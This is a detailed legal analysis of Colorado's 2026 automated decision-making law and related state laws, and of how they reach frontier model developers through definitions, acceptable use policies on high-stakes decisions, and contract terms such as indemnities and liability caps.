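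Exemptions reduce the number of deployers with a reason to ask developers for documentation. Except in employment decisions, the documentation and notice rules mostly don't apply to hospitals, health insurers and other organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, or to their contractors. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms in insurance count as compliant in their insurance business.

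### Three cases

Suppose an employer with five staff pastes résumés into a consumer chatbot and asks for a score out of 100. Colorado's act has no minimum size for deployers, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, so this employer is a deployer if the scores materially influence whom it interviews. If it asks only for summaries and reads them itself, it is probably outside the act, which excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two consumer organisations, CFA and Fairplay, argued for a similar line in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), where they said the act should apply when someone uses ChatGPT to generate a score for a decision.

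It is less clear whether the company behind the chatbot becomes a statutory developer. The exclusion for general chatbots requires that no "person" intend the technology for consequential decisions, and this employer clearly does. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology firms, raised this problem in *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026) and asked for a rule that a developer does not lose the exclusion because of a customer's intention it didn't share.

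Whether the exclusion applies makes little difference in this case, because without it the company would owe documentation only if the chatbot had been sold or set up for such decisions. An ordinary consumer subscription is not sold or set up for them, so the whole burden falls on the employer. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, a deployer violates the act if it cannot explain how the technology influenced an adverse decision. An employer that takes this seriously would have to stop asking the chatbot for scores or buy a product that comes with documentation.

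In the second case, a vendor builds hiring software that sends requests to another company's model through an API. The vendor is a developer because it sells a covered ADMT, and its customers are deployers. Whether the model's maker is also a developer depends on its dealings with the vendor. If the vendor signed up online for a model that the maker markets for general business use, the maker is probably not a developer. If the maker negotiated a contract that names résumé screening, or published a case study about the vendor's product, it almost certainly is a developer, because it has contracted or advertised its model for that use and can't plausibly deny knowing about the product.

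This vendor would be a "midstream developer" under the August draft and would have to ask for the documentation that upstream developers have created under the act. But a model developer outside the definition has no duty to create any, so the vendor could comply by asking and receiving nothing, and its customers would be no better informed.

The draft also defines a midstream developer as a company that integrates a covered ADMT into its own product. That assumes the language model is itself a covered ADMT, though the statute would more naturally treat it as a component. The draft refers to developer documentation under section 1704, but that section deals with deployers' notices. The department presumably meant section 1702.

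The result is much clearer in the third case, where the model developer sells its own hiring product. The product is a covered ADMT marketed for employment decisions, and none of the exclusions applies, so the company owes documentation to every Colorado employer that deploys it. Unlike an ordinary vendor, the company can describe the training data in detail because it trained the model itself. Moving the product into a subsidiary probably wouldn't remove the documentation duty, because the exclusion for repurposed systems requires an unaffiliated party and the parent would know how the subsidiary was using its model.

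The act most clearly covers a frontier developer that offers its own hiring products. A developer that wants to avoid the duties can leave such products to vendors and keep its own marketing general.

### What counts as actual knowledge

Neither the act nor the August draft's list of definitions explains "actual knowledge". A model developer may know that a vendor sells hiring software but not whether its scores materially influence anyone's decisions, since that depends on each employer. Knowledge may also be confined to one part of the company. A sales engineer who helps the vendor test its instructions on sample résumés knows what the product is for, while the legal department may never have heard of it. An automated monitoring system could label a customer's traffic as recruitment without any employee reading the label.

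The exclusion applies if someone integrates the component without the maker's knowledge. It is unclear whether knowledge gained after integration counts. If it doesn't, a model developer that finds out a year later keeps its exclusion. But section 1702(5) applies when a developer "becomes aware" of a use, which suggests that the legislature thought later knowledge should matter.

In June, the department asked what facts should show that a component is meant for a covered ADMT. CCIA proposed looking at whether the contract authorises or contemplates consequential decisions, whether the developer provides configuration guidance or templates for them, and whether the technology is purpose-built for a covered domain. It also listed facts that should not amount to actual knowledge on their own:

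- general descriptions of what a system can do
- a customer's decision to integrate the technology without the developer's knowledge or authorisation
- inquiries from customers about using it for consequential decisions
- published examples that happen to include covered domains among others.

Part of this list is sensible, because every capable language model can score résumés, so that ability doesn't show what its developer knows. The proposal on inquiries is harder to defend. A vendor that asks which model works best for its résumé screener has told the model developer nearly everything the developer would need to know. If the state adopted the whole list, a company could know about a hiring product in the ordinary sense without legally counting as knowing about it.

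Even without CCIA's list, the standard gives model developers a reason not to ask customers what they are building. A company that requires customers to declare this will learn about more hiring products than if it let them sign up with a credit card, and it may acquire duties as a result. Few companies are likely to stay ignorant just to avoid Colorado's documentation rules, because they have other reasons to find out, such as catching misuse and selling more to large customers. But the incentive still discourages the sharing of information that the act is meant to produce.

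### The rulemaking

Colorado's attorney general could settle some of this through rules. According to the office's timetable, it took informal comments until 13 July, filed a formal draft on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. The June paper included questions about whether the definitions of developer and deployer were sufficient and whether the rules should account for other roles. The August draft's main addition was the midstream developer.

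In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law also asked what duties should apply when a vendor runs the technology on a deployer's behalf, as when a staffing agency scores candidates for an employer. It asked whether developers should have to disclose their tests and the results, or state that they had done no testing. A disclosure rule would give statutory developers some reason to test, since few would want to tell customers that they hadn't. It would directly affect a model developer only if that company was also a statutory developer.

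The choice with the widest effect on who counts as a developer was how to define "materially influence". If no deployer uses a system in a way that materially influences a decision, the system isn't a covered ADMT and its seller has no duties. The act requires an output to be more than a "de minimis", or negligible, factor in the decision, and the notice offered two definitions of that term. Under the broader standard, a factor was negligible only if its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental. Under the narrower one, a factor could count as negligible if other, independent information played a significantly larger role.

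If an automated score counts for a tenth of a hiring decision and interviews count for the rest, the broader standard would probably cover the score, but the narrower one might not. Both would likely cover the Denver résumé screener.

The department chose the narrower standard in its interim draft of 6 October, according to Crenshaw, who welcomed the choice on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. In its July comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) had warned that the act could cover "a very broad range of ordinary business activity". CCIA had also asked for a higher threshold, citing California's, which is met only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

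The Chamber's other requests would affect developers mainly by changing what deployers must find out. The interim draft presumes that a deployer knows where its vendor got any personal data used in a decision, including sources further upstream. Crenshaw asked the department to drop that presumption and to let deployers name only categories of sources. This would spare employers some difficult research, but it would also remove a reason for them to question vendors and for vendors to question the companies that supply them. The Chamber also wants the rules to apply no earlier than twelve months after the final text is published.

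In their July comments, EPIC and its partners supported the act's definitions of ADMT and material influence and took no position on who should count as a developer. But they asked that notices to consumers include details of the training data and ongoing testing procedures, and that deployers carry out risk assessments before using a system. An employer could hardly describe a language model's training data without help from the company that trained it, so these proposals would put more pressure on model developers than the Chamber's would.

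They also want the attorney general to make little use of the act's 60-day period for correcting violations, which protects developers as well as deployers. They argue that when a company fixes its paperwork two months later, a rejected applicant still doesn't get the job. At the October hearing, EPIC's Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The attorney general appears not to have issued final rules by early December, less than a month before the deadline.

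### How far other states' laws extend

Texas defines developers more broadly than Colorado but requires much less of them. Under TRAIGA, a developer is anyone who develops an AI system that is offered, sold or otherwise provided in the state, and frontier developers clearly qualify. But the law's discrimination rule requires intent, which disparate impact alone doesn't prove, so a developer would not violate it just because its general-purpose model scored one group lower. When investigating a complaint, the Texas attorney general can demand information about a system's training data and known limitations, so a model developer might have to produce documents that no Colorado vendor could obtain.

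Illinois's HB 3773 amends the state's Human Rights Act and has no category for developers, so it imposes duties on a frontier developer only when the developer uses AI on its own job applicants and staff.

California's ADMT regulations apply to businesses covered by the state's privacy act, and Zweifel-Keegan puts one threshold for coverage at about $28 million in annual revenue. Frontier developers easily exceed that, but most of the ADMT duties concern a business's own significant decisions about people. California lacks Colorado's documentation duty but requires a risk assessment when a business processes consumers' personal information to train an ADMT, as EPIC, CFA and Fairplay point out. A company that trains a hiring system on Californians' data can therefore have obligations even if it never uses the system.

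Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, a bill similar to Colorado's first act, in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March. The bill would have placed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, which it limited to systems "specifically intended" to make consequential decisions or to be a substantial factor in them. A general-purpose model that a vendor later used for hiring would probably have fallen outside that definition. Colorado's component clause is wider because it can cover a model developer that merely advertises or contracts for such a use.

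## Acceptable use policies and high-stakes decisions

Whether Colorado's law covers a chatbot depends partly on which uses its developer prohibits. Developers set these limits in acceptable use policies, which also apply in states that have no AI law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict the use of their models for high-stakes decisions. None of their main policies now bans this use outright, although Google's and Anthropic's came close in 2023.

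### What the current policies require

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. An action counts as high-stakes if it materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or "other consequential interests". The sensitive areas include employment, housing, education, credit, insurance, law and medicine. The policies don't specify what human review involves, and they don't require anyone to tell the affected person about the AI.

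A separate rule prohibits building or offering a tool that gives others tailored advice requiring a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. As worded, the rule does not restrict a person who asks ChatGPT about their own rash.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has more detailed requirements for eleven areas, which together cover all seven domains in Colorado's law. In employment, they apply to screening, ranking and rejecting candidates, setting pay, and evaluating workers. A qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone uses it to implement a decision. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI helped produce the recommendation. Both requirements also apply to individual legal, medical and financial advice.

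Anthropic waives the review for some decisions that entirely favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. A partial approval doesn't qualify, and the waiver doesn't cover hiring or lending.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the shortest of the three on this subject. It forbids automated decisions that have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" if they are made without human supervision in a high-risk domain, such as employment, healthcare, finance or housing. It doesn't require disclosure to the affected person.

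The Denver employer would probably break Anthropic's policy, because its recruiter read only the thirty applications with the highest scores. If 400 people applied, a qualified person should have reviewed the other 370 too, but that review would remove much of the reason for buying the software. Under OpenAI's policy, the employer might argue that choosing the cut-off counted as human review. Google's requirement is probably the easiest to meet, because a manager can supervise a process without looking at each case.

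Anthropic requires human review before a decision is made, which is stricter than Colorado's requirement of review on request afterwards. Its disclosure requirement is weaker than Colorado's because its customers don't have to name Anthropic or the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic each apply a single policy to consumers and businesses. Anthropic's extends to the end users of other companies' products, so it covers the Denver employer even if the employer has a contract only with its vendor. Both companies can make exceptions, OpenAI for specific partners and Anthropic for certain government customers. Google's policy applies to the Google products that refer to it. Google's separate *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* is stricter because it bans automated decisions in employment, healthcare and similar areas, even supervised ones.

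### How the clauses changed

The table sets the main changes to these policies beside the state laws.

| Date | Developers' policies | State and city laws |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | OpenAI adds guidance on what it disallows in high-risk industries | |
| 14 March 2023 | Google bans automated decisions in employment, finance, housing and similar areas | |
| 5 July 2023 | | New York City starts enforcing its hiring law |
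| 15 September 2023 | Anthropic bans businesses from automating decisions on jobs, housing and credit | |
| 17 May 2024 | | Colorado's governor signs the first act |
| 6 June 2024 | Anthropic replaces its ban with review and disclosure | |
| August 2024 | | Illinois adopts HB 3773 |
| 17 December 2024 | Google limits its ban to decisions "without human supervision" | |
| September 2025 | Anthropic limits its requirements to consumer-facing outputs | California adopts its ADMT regulations |
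| 29 October 2025 | OpenAI's new single policy bans automating high-stakes decisions without human review | |
| 1 January 2026 | | Illinois and Texas laws take effect |
| 14 May 2026 | | Colorado's governor signs the replacement act |
| 12 November 2026 | Anthropic lists eleven high-risk areas and drops the consumer-facing limit | |
| 20 November 2026 | OpenAI's clause covers "actions" as well as decisions | |
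| 1 January 2027 | | Colorado and California ADMT duties start |

Google's and Anthropic's bans predate Colorado's first act, so Colorado can't have caused them. New York City and Quebec had already adopted their rules in 2021, but New York City's law requires audits and notices and doesn't restrict automation. Both companies also had a larger market to consider, the EU, where the General Data Protection Regulation has restricted significant decisions based solely on automated processing since 2018. That restriction is close to what both companies banned.

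Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) put its ban under a heading about content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead", so a customer could have read it as forbidding only deceptive uses. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) more clearly barred businesses from making automated decisions about people's employability, creditworthiness or eligibility for housing.

Both companies later replaced these bans with conditions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) took effect twenty days after Governor Polis signed Colorado's first act. It named résumé screening as a high-risk use and allowed it if a qualified professional reviewed decisions about individuals and the business disclosed its use of Anthropic's services. Anthropic's 2023 policy already required review and disclosure from businesses that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice. The company seems to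 have extended that earlier rule to decisions it had previously banned, although the timing suggests that Colorado's act may also have influenced the change.

Google added the words "without human supervision" six months later. PPC Land's *Google updates Prohibited Use Policy for generative AI with clearer guidelines* (2024) reports that Google described the revision as clarifying existing rules. If that description is accurate, Google had always meant to allow supervised decisions, and the 2023 text overstated the ban.

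Anthropic came closest to crediting the law in *Usage policy update* (2025), which lists "regulatory developments" among four considerations behind that year's revision but doesn't name a law. The revision narrowed the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs, excluding dealings between businesses. This left a gap for hiring software, because a vendor sells it to an employer and the applicant never sees the score. The November 2026 version closes the gap by covering anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation.

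The companies may also have followed each other. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's commentary on the October 2025 revision, notes that OpenAI's new rule on licensed advice mirrored changes Anthropic had announced that August.

Developers appear to have copied other parts of their policies from a statute, the EU AI Act. Anthropic's June 2024 policy prohibits using biometric data to infer traits ranging from race and trade union membership to sexual orientation. The Act, which the European Parliament had approved that March, lists the same traits in the same order. OpenAI forbids inferring emotions at work or in education except for medical or safety reasons, which is also an EU rule. Its changelog records an update to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws" on 29 January 2025, four days before the EU's prohibitions began to apply.

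Nothing in the clauses on high-stakes decisions is as clearly traceable to Colorado. None of the three policies uses the term "consequential decision". OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) may show some influence from the 2024 act, because its sensitive areas include "essential government services" and legal matters, both of which the act covered. But the phrase is fairly generic, and the same list includes critical infrastructure, migration and product safety components, which come from the EU's high-risk categories and have no equivalent among Colorado's domains.

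Colorado's 2026 act could have influenced the details of Anthropic's latest text, but this is harder to judge. Anthropic requires a reviewer with training or experience and the authority to change a recommendation, and the act similarly requires a trained reviewer who can modify or override a decision. The similar wording doesn't establish influence, because anyone trying to define proper human review might arrive at those requirements. In *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic attributes its annual revisions to its models' changing capabilities and customer feedback.

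### Colorado's exclusion for natural-language tools

Section 6-1-1701(2)(b)(III) of Colorado's 2026 act gives developers a specific reason to change their use policies. It excludes chatbots and similar tools that nobody markets, configures or intends for consequential decisions. The exclusion also requires the tool to have a use policy that "prohibits generated content to be used in a consequential decision".

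The 2024 act had a similar exclusion, but it required a policy that prohibited generating discriminatory or harmful content. A developer can help enforce such a policy by training the model to refuse certain requests or by filtering its answers. The 2026 condition concerns what a person does with an answer afterwards, which the developer usually can't see.

Read literally, the new condition requires an outright ban, and none of the three main policies contains one. A policy that lets an employer use a score after human review doesn't prohibit using that score in a hiring decision. A developer could reply that if the reviewer exercises independent judgment, the decision is the reviewer's own and the output isn't "used in" it. ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, offers some support, suggesting that a system might not materially influence a decision if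 a person reviews every output alongside the inputs and reaches an independent view.

But ZwillGen also notes that Colorado has no general exclusion for human-reviewed decisions. ZwillGen's suggestion concerns how an employer handles particular decisions, but the exclusion depends on what the policy prohibits for everyone. A reviewer who reads a résumé carefully may still give the score some weight, and all three policies allow that. The literal reading therefore seems stronger, unless Colorado's attorney general or a court decides that the legislature can't have meant to exclude so few chatbots.

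ZwillGen expects this exclusion to exempt most general-purpose chatbots from the act if their developers configure and govern them properly. It advises developers to make clear in their marketing and contracts that the systems aren't meant for consequential decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their policies in October, five months after Polis signed the act, but neither added the necessary sentence, so the exclusion has had no visible effect on either policy so far.

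Developers may gain little from a flat ban on high-stakes uses, because the act's documentation duties rarely apply to a general chatbot. A ban would also turn away businesses that want to use the models for lending or recruitment with proper review. A developer could write separate policies for its consumer chatbot and its business customers, but OpenAI would then have to undo part of the policy merger it completed in October 2025.

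The exclusion can reward a prohibition that exists only on paper, because the act doesn't require the developer to monitor or enforce its policy. The first condition limits this somewhat, but a company that bans hiring decisions in its policy and doesn't advertise its chatbot to recruiters can still ignore employers who paste in résumés anyway.

Suppose one chatbot's policy bans hiring decisions, but an employer still uses it to reject applicants without reading their applications. Another chatbot's policy allows them after human review, and a second employer reviews every application. The second employer's applicants get better treatment, but only the first chatbot meets the policy condition. If either a ban or mandatory human review met the condition, it would not penalise the more useful policy.

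The exclusion probably doesn't matter for the Denver vendor, because a model that returns scores to the vendor's software isn't obviously communicating with consumers. A ban could still help the model's developer, since it is hard to argue that the developer contracted for a use it prohibited.

### What developers can see and punish

A developer can often detect a request for malware from the request itself. Violations of the rules on high-stakes decisions are much harder to detect, because whether the use is acceptable depends on what people do with the output later, outside the developer's systems. The Denver vendor's software would send the model the same résumé and instructions whether a recruiter later read the application or the employer rejected the applicant automatically. A very high volume of scores might arouse suspicion, but the developer would have to ask the vendor whether anyone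 was reviewing the applications, and the vendor might have to ask the employer.

Some business customers also have zero-retention terms, under which the developer doesn't store their prompts and outputs. Automated checks can still run while the model is responding, but the developer can't review past requests after a complaint to see how a customer was using the model.

OpenAI used to know more about what its customers were building. According to its changelog, it required developers to get their applications approved until October 2022 and to register them until November 2022. It then switched to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. Under the older system, OpenAI would probably have learned about a résumé screener before it reached an employer. The change came about eighteen months before Colorado's first act, so that law can't have prompted it.

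Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, notes that Anthropic used to threaten action if it learned of a violation and can now act if it suspects one. Its penalties now also include warnings and limits on access. The lower threshold could matter for high-stakes decisions, since Anthropic will rarely have proof that a customer skipped a review.

Google says it uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations of its generative AI policy. *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a Google help page on enforcement, gives examples that include fraud, privacy violations and attempts to get around safety protections, but not automated hiring or lending decisions. Repeated violations can lead to restrictions on a customer's AI products or Google account, which the customer can appeal.

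Model developers do penalize users for breaking their terms, at least for other violations. In late 2026, the suspension of a software developer's Google account caused a public dispute over the terms of Google's coding tool, Antigravity. *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google then promised that people who broke the tool's rules would lose access only to that tool. No model developer appears to have announced that it cut off a customer for making employment, credit or housing decisions without human review. Some may have done so privately, and a private warning to a vendor might be enough.

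Published figures on compliance are also scarce, though Anthropic has produced some for elections. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations and found requests that violated Anthropic's election rules in about 0.002 per cent, or one in 50,000. The company could count these violations because they were visible in the conversations. The figures come from its consumer app and do not cover traffic from a vendor's software. A similar study of hiring could count requests to rank candidates, but would need information from employers to find out how many people reviewed the rankings.

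### Controls, or a way to assign responsibility

These policies could plausibly control behaviour even with little enforcement. A vendor that depends on one company's model could lose its whole product if it lost access, so even a small chance of suspension may be worth avoiding. Large businesses have lawyers who read the terms, and a vendor can build a review screen once for all its customers. Anthropic's policy also applies in states that give job applicants no right to human review.

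The opposing view is that the policies mainly make customers responsible. Anthropic holds the qualified reviewer responsible for whether the advice or decision is sound, and users responsible for what their AI agents do. OpenAI says that its rules don't replace legal or professional duties. FindLaw, a legal information site, was sceptical of OpenAI's October 2025 revision and suggested that OpenAI's products might be offering "a figurative nudge and a wink" along with their answers. If the Denver employer rejects the woman without a review, it has broken a rule that she can't enforce, and the developer can point out that it prohibited what the employer did.

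For hiring and lending, the second view fits the evidence better. The policies set a standard, and careful vendors probably follow it. But a developer has no routine way to check whether anyone reviewed a decision, and the clause gives the developer some protection whether or not customers comply.

State law may give customers a stronger reason to carry out the reviews. ZwillGen notes that California's definition of ADMT excludes systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review. A California employer that reviews every recommendation, as Anthropic requires, might therefore avoid the state's ADMT duties. The rule on deployers would then make Anthropic's policy more effective even if Anthropic did nothing.

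Developers could check more than they do. Anthropic already requires customers to apply to special programmes for adjusted safeguards on certain cybersecurity and life-sciences work. OpenAI requires prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for services that give others direct access to its models. Neither company's policy requires a vendor to get approval before building a résumé screener. With such a rule, a developer would know which customers to question, but it would also have actual knowledge of the hiring product, which could make it a statutory developer under Colorado's law.

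## Contracts between model developers, vendors and deployers

Besides an acceptable use policy, a model developer's contract with its customers sets out which laws each side must obey, what the developer promises about the model and who pays if someone sues. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms leave most of the risk of a bad hiring decision with the vendor, which can use similar terms to pass it on to the employer. From January 2027, Colorado's act will void some of the clauses that shift this risk.

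### How health privacy law reaches model developers

Companies can also use contracts to pass legal duties upstream to their suppliers, a practice called flow-down. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, is an established example. If a Denver hospital uses a vendor's software to summarise patients' notes, and the software sends the notes to a frontier developer's model, the hospital must have a "business associate" contract with the vendor. The vendor must have one with the model developer, because a subcontractor that receives patient records is also a business associate.

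The hospital would break the law by sharing the records without a contract, so it can't waive the contract in a negotiation. Federal regulations also specify terms the contract must contain, including that the business associate protect the records, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. Regulators can fine a business associate directly, even if it never signed a contract, because its status depends on what it does with the records.

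Model developers have adapted their contracts to these rules. An older version of OpenAI's standard contract, the *Business Terms*, barred customers from processing protected health information unless they had signed a business associate agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI now also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, and its *Service terms* (2026) apply a business associate addendum to patient data that customers send through that product. Privacy laws have had a similar effect. OpenAI's main services agreement includes a separate addendum on processing personal data (OpenAI, 2025).

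HIPAA, a rule that applies first to hospitals, has changed a frontier developer's contracts and probably its products. But it mainly governs how companies store, use and share data, so a developer can comply through security and access controls without changing how its model responds to a patient's notes.

Colorado's ADMT act does much less to pass duties along through contracts. It doesn't require an employer to sign any particular contract before using a vendor's software, and it doesn't list terms that the vendor must get from a model developer. The attorney general can enforce the documentation duties against a model developer only if that company counts as a developer under the act. Under the enacted text, the employer owes a rejected applicant the software's version number and data sources only to the extent that the developer has supplied them. A hospital, by contrast, has to stop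 sharing records if it doesn't have the right contract.

Colorado's law exempts HIPAA organisations and their contractors. A model developer that signs a business associate contract with a hospital for a triage tool therefore takes on federal privacy duties but avoids Colorado's documentation duties for that tool.

### What the standard terms require

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement. An indemnity is a promise to cover specified losses that the other party suffers.

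| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Who carries the duty or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | Each side obeys the laws on its own role | Customer must not use the service unlawfully | Mostly the customer |
| Outputs | Customer judges whether they suit its use and need human review | Customer is "solely responsible" for their use | Customer |
| Warranty | "As is", with no promise of accuracy | Service matches its documentation; otherwise "as is" | Mostly the customer |
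| Developer's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Developer, for those claims only |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims about its inputs or forbidden uses | Claims about its applications, content or breaches | Customer |
| Liability cap | Twelve months' fees, except for indemnities | Twelve months' fees, with exceptions that include indemnities and gross negligence | Whoever suffers the larger loss, usually the customer |
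| Audit | No customer right; customer must answer questions about its use | Copy of a security audit once a year, on request | Mostly the customer |
| Model changes | No promised notice | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality; customer may then leave | Mostly the customer |

OpenAI's current agreement is dated January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks the agreement, quotes the same exclusion of indirect damages and the same right to leave after an update, and its summary gives the same twelve-month cap. The agreement still had the January date when ConductAtlas last captured it in October, five months after Governor Polis signed Colorado's act, so OpenAI's main contract shows no response to the act. Anthropic's terms don't mention the act either, though either company may have agreed to different terms privately.

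Anthropic's contractual promise to obey the laws that apply to providing its services could slightly help a vendor. If Anthropic counted as a developer under Colorado's act and withheld documents the act requires, it might breach its contract as well as the law. But the act requires developers to give those documents to deployers, so the vendor might struggle to show that it had lost anything.

Employers usually have no contract with the model developer. Under xAI's customer agreement, for example, a vendor that builds on xAI's models is responsible to xAI for each end user, and the end users have no direct contract with xAI.

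Buying a model through a cloud company adds another party to the arrangement. Anthropic (2024) wrote separate terms for customers using its models on Vertex AI, a Google cloud service. Google hosted and managed the system, but customers still agreed to Anthropic's terms and had to secure their own Google accounts.

The indemnities show that developers will accept some legal risk. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes how Anthropic came to cover business customers against copyright claims, as its competitors already did. Nearly every business customer worries about copyright, and the developer chose the training data. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic covers discrimination claims in its standard terms. Fewer customers worry about those claims, whose causes are harder to separate.

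Even OpenAI's protection against copyright claims excludes infringing outputs that a customer has modified or used in combination with another company's product. A vendor that combines a model's output with its own scoring software could easily fall within that exception.

Customers give broader indemnities, especially under OpenAI's agreement. A résumé screener is a "customer application", so the vendor must cover OpenAI's losses from a discrimination claim related to it, even if the vendor followed every rule. Anthropic's clause covers only claims about the customer's inputs or a forbidden use. A résumé is an input, so Anthropic could argue that the clause covers a claim about résumé scoring. But unlike OpenAI's May 2025 clause, Anthropic's terms exclude losses to the extent they arise from its own violation of the law.

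The liability caps apply to both sides but do not apply to indemnities, so the vendor may have to cover the model developer's whole loss if an applicant sues the developer. If the vendor loses customers because the model produced biased scores, it can usually recover no more than a year's fees from the developer, and the terms also generally exclude lost profits.

OpenAI's promise to give notice of updates is also narrower than Colorado's rule. Suppose a new version of a model handles more languages but gives older applicants lower scores. Its functionality has arguably improved, so OpenAI's clause wouldn't require notice. Under Colorado's rule, a statutory developer would have to tell deployers if it should have expected the lower scores.

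Anthropic's terms also let it respond quickly to new laws. It normally gives thirty days' notice of changes to its terms, but a change made in response to a law takes effect as soon as Anthropic posts it or notifies the customer. Anthropic may also suspend a customer if serving that customer would materially increase its costs. If a state rule made vendors of hiring software expensive to serve, Anthropic could use that clause to stop serving them.

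### Studies of AI contracts

Other AI companies' contracts follow a similar pattern. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* analysed data from TermScout, a company that certifies technology contracts. State of AI, a site that compiles statistics, lists the main results from March 2025:

- 88 per cent of AI vendors capped their own liability, compared with 81 per cent of vendors of ordinary online software.
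- 33 per cent offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims.
- 17 per cent promised full compliance with regulations.
- 17 per cent warranted that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42 per cent for ordinary online software.

The list omits the number of contracts, so small differences, such as 88 versus 81 per cent, may not mean much. The gap in documentation warranties is much larger and therefore more informative. The figures also suggest that a typical AI vendor offers less protection than a frontier developer, since Anthropic and OpenAI both cover intellectual property claims. An employer may therefore get worse terms from its vendor than the vendor gets from the model developer.

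*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) coded AI providers' terms on ownership, liability, data and delegation. It notes that OpenAI's terms give users ownership of a model's output and make them responsible for checking it. Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, studied the terms six generative AI services offer EU consumers. All six disclaimed any assurance about the service's quality, availability or appropriateness, whether or not the customer paid. A small employer that pastes résumés into a consumer chatbot would probably be using it under terms like these.

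Large customers can negotiate a vendor's published terms. IPO's *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (2026), from an association of intellectual property owners, treats statutory and regulatory liability for "unwanted outcomes" as a separate item to negotiate. National Law Review advises customers to ask for an indemnity against biased outputs, and suggests that if the vendor refuses, the refusal can lead to a discussion about bias detection or human review. That would be useful to job applicants, since a contract that requires testing may prevent some harm, while an indemnity only determines who pays for it. However, this advice isn't evidence that customers get better terms when they ask.

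### What governments have negotiated

The clearest evidence of negotiated terms comes from the US federal government. In April 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), its purchasing agency, approved a version of OpenAI's services agreement for sale through Carahsoft, a technology reseller. It differs from the standard agreement in several ways:

- The customer gives OpenAI no indemnity.
- Disputes follow federal contract law instead of going to arbitration.
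- OpenAI refunds unused fees if it discontinues a service that the customer has bought.
- OpenAI can suspend the service when the law or a security emergency requires it, but no longer simply because a customer broke its policies.

The last change weakens OpenAI's main way of enforcing its use policy. A federal agency that skipped a required human review would still breach the contract, but OpenAI couldn't suspend the service for that reason alone.

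A version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for government buyers, also offered through Carahsoft, adds a warranty that its services "have been developed and are intended to operate in accordance with" the relevant model cards. This makes the published description of a model part of a contractual promise. If a model card reported how the model ranked identical résumés under different names, a buyer could cite that result in a dispute. The word "intended" weakens the promise, though, because Anthropic could argue that it had intended the model to behave as described, even if it didn't. Anthropic also agreed that changes to its usage policy normally won't apply until the buyer's current order ends.

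Both versions still make the customer responsible for outputs and generally cap liability at twelve months' fees. So even the federal government didn't get a promise about how the models treat the people it makes decisions about.

The government's size may explain some of these concessions, but federal law better explains the missing indemnity. The Anti-Deficiency Act prevents agencies from promising money that Congress hasn't provided, and Anthropic's terms cite it as the reason certain federal buyers owe no indemnity. A buyer is in a stronger position to refuse a clause when the law prevents it from accepting. Colorado's ban on some indemnities could give vendors and employers the same advantage.

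State and local agencies can also buy information technology through GSA's contracts. A Colorado county that bought Anthropic's models this way to help assess benefit claims could get the model-card warranty. Anthropic exempts only federal buyers from the customer indemnity, but the indemnity applies to other buyers only as far as the law allows. These protections come from federal purchasing rules, so they are not evidence that state purchasing has changed a frontier developer's terms. California does ask bidders for state contracts to disclose generative AI and complete a fact sheet about it, but this binds a model developer directly only if the developer is the bidder.

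### Colorado's rules on fault and indemnities

Section 6-1-1707 of Colorado's act applies to lawsuits under the state's existing discrimination laws when a covered ADMT materially influenced the decision. It affects how the companies divide the loss, but gives applicants no new right to sue.

Under Colorado's new act, courts must decide how much of the fault belongs to each deployer and developer. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contrasts this with joint and several liability under the original law, which lets a claimant collect the whole award from any one of the companies responsible. The new act doesn't create joint and several liability, but leaves it in place where existing law allows it.

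Developers share the liability only for uses they intended, advertised, contracted for or otherwise endorsed, and only if the product materially influenced the decision that broke the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) calls the protection for unintended uses a significant change from the 2024 act.

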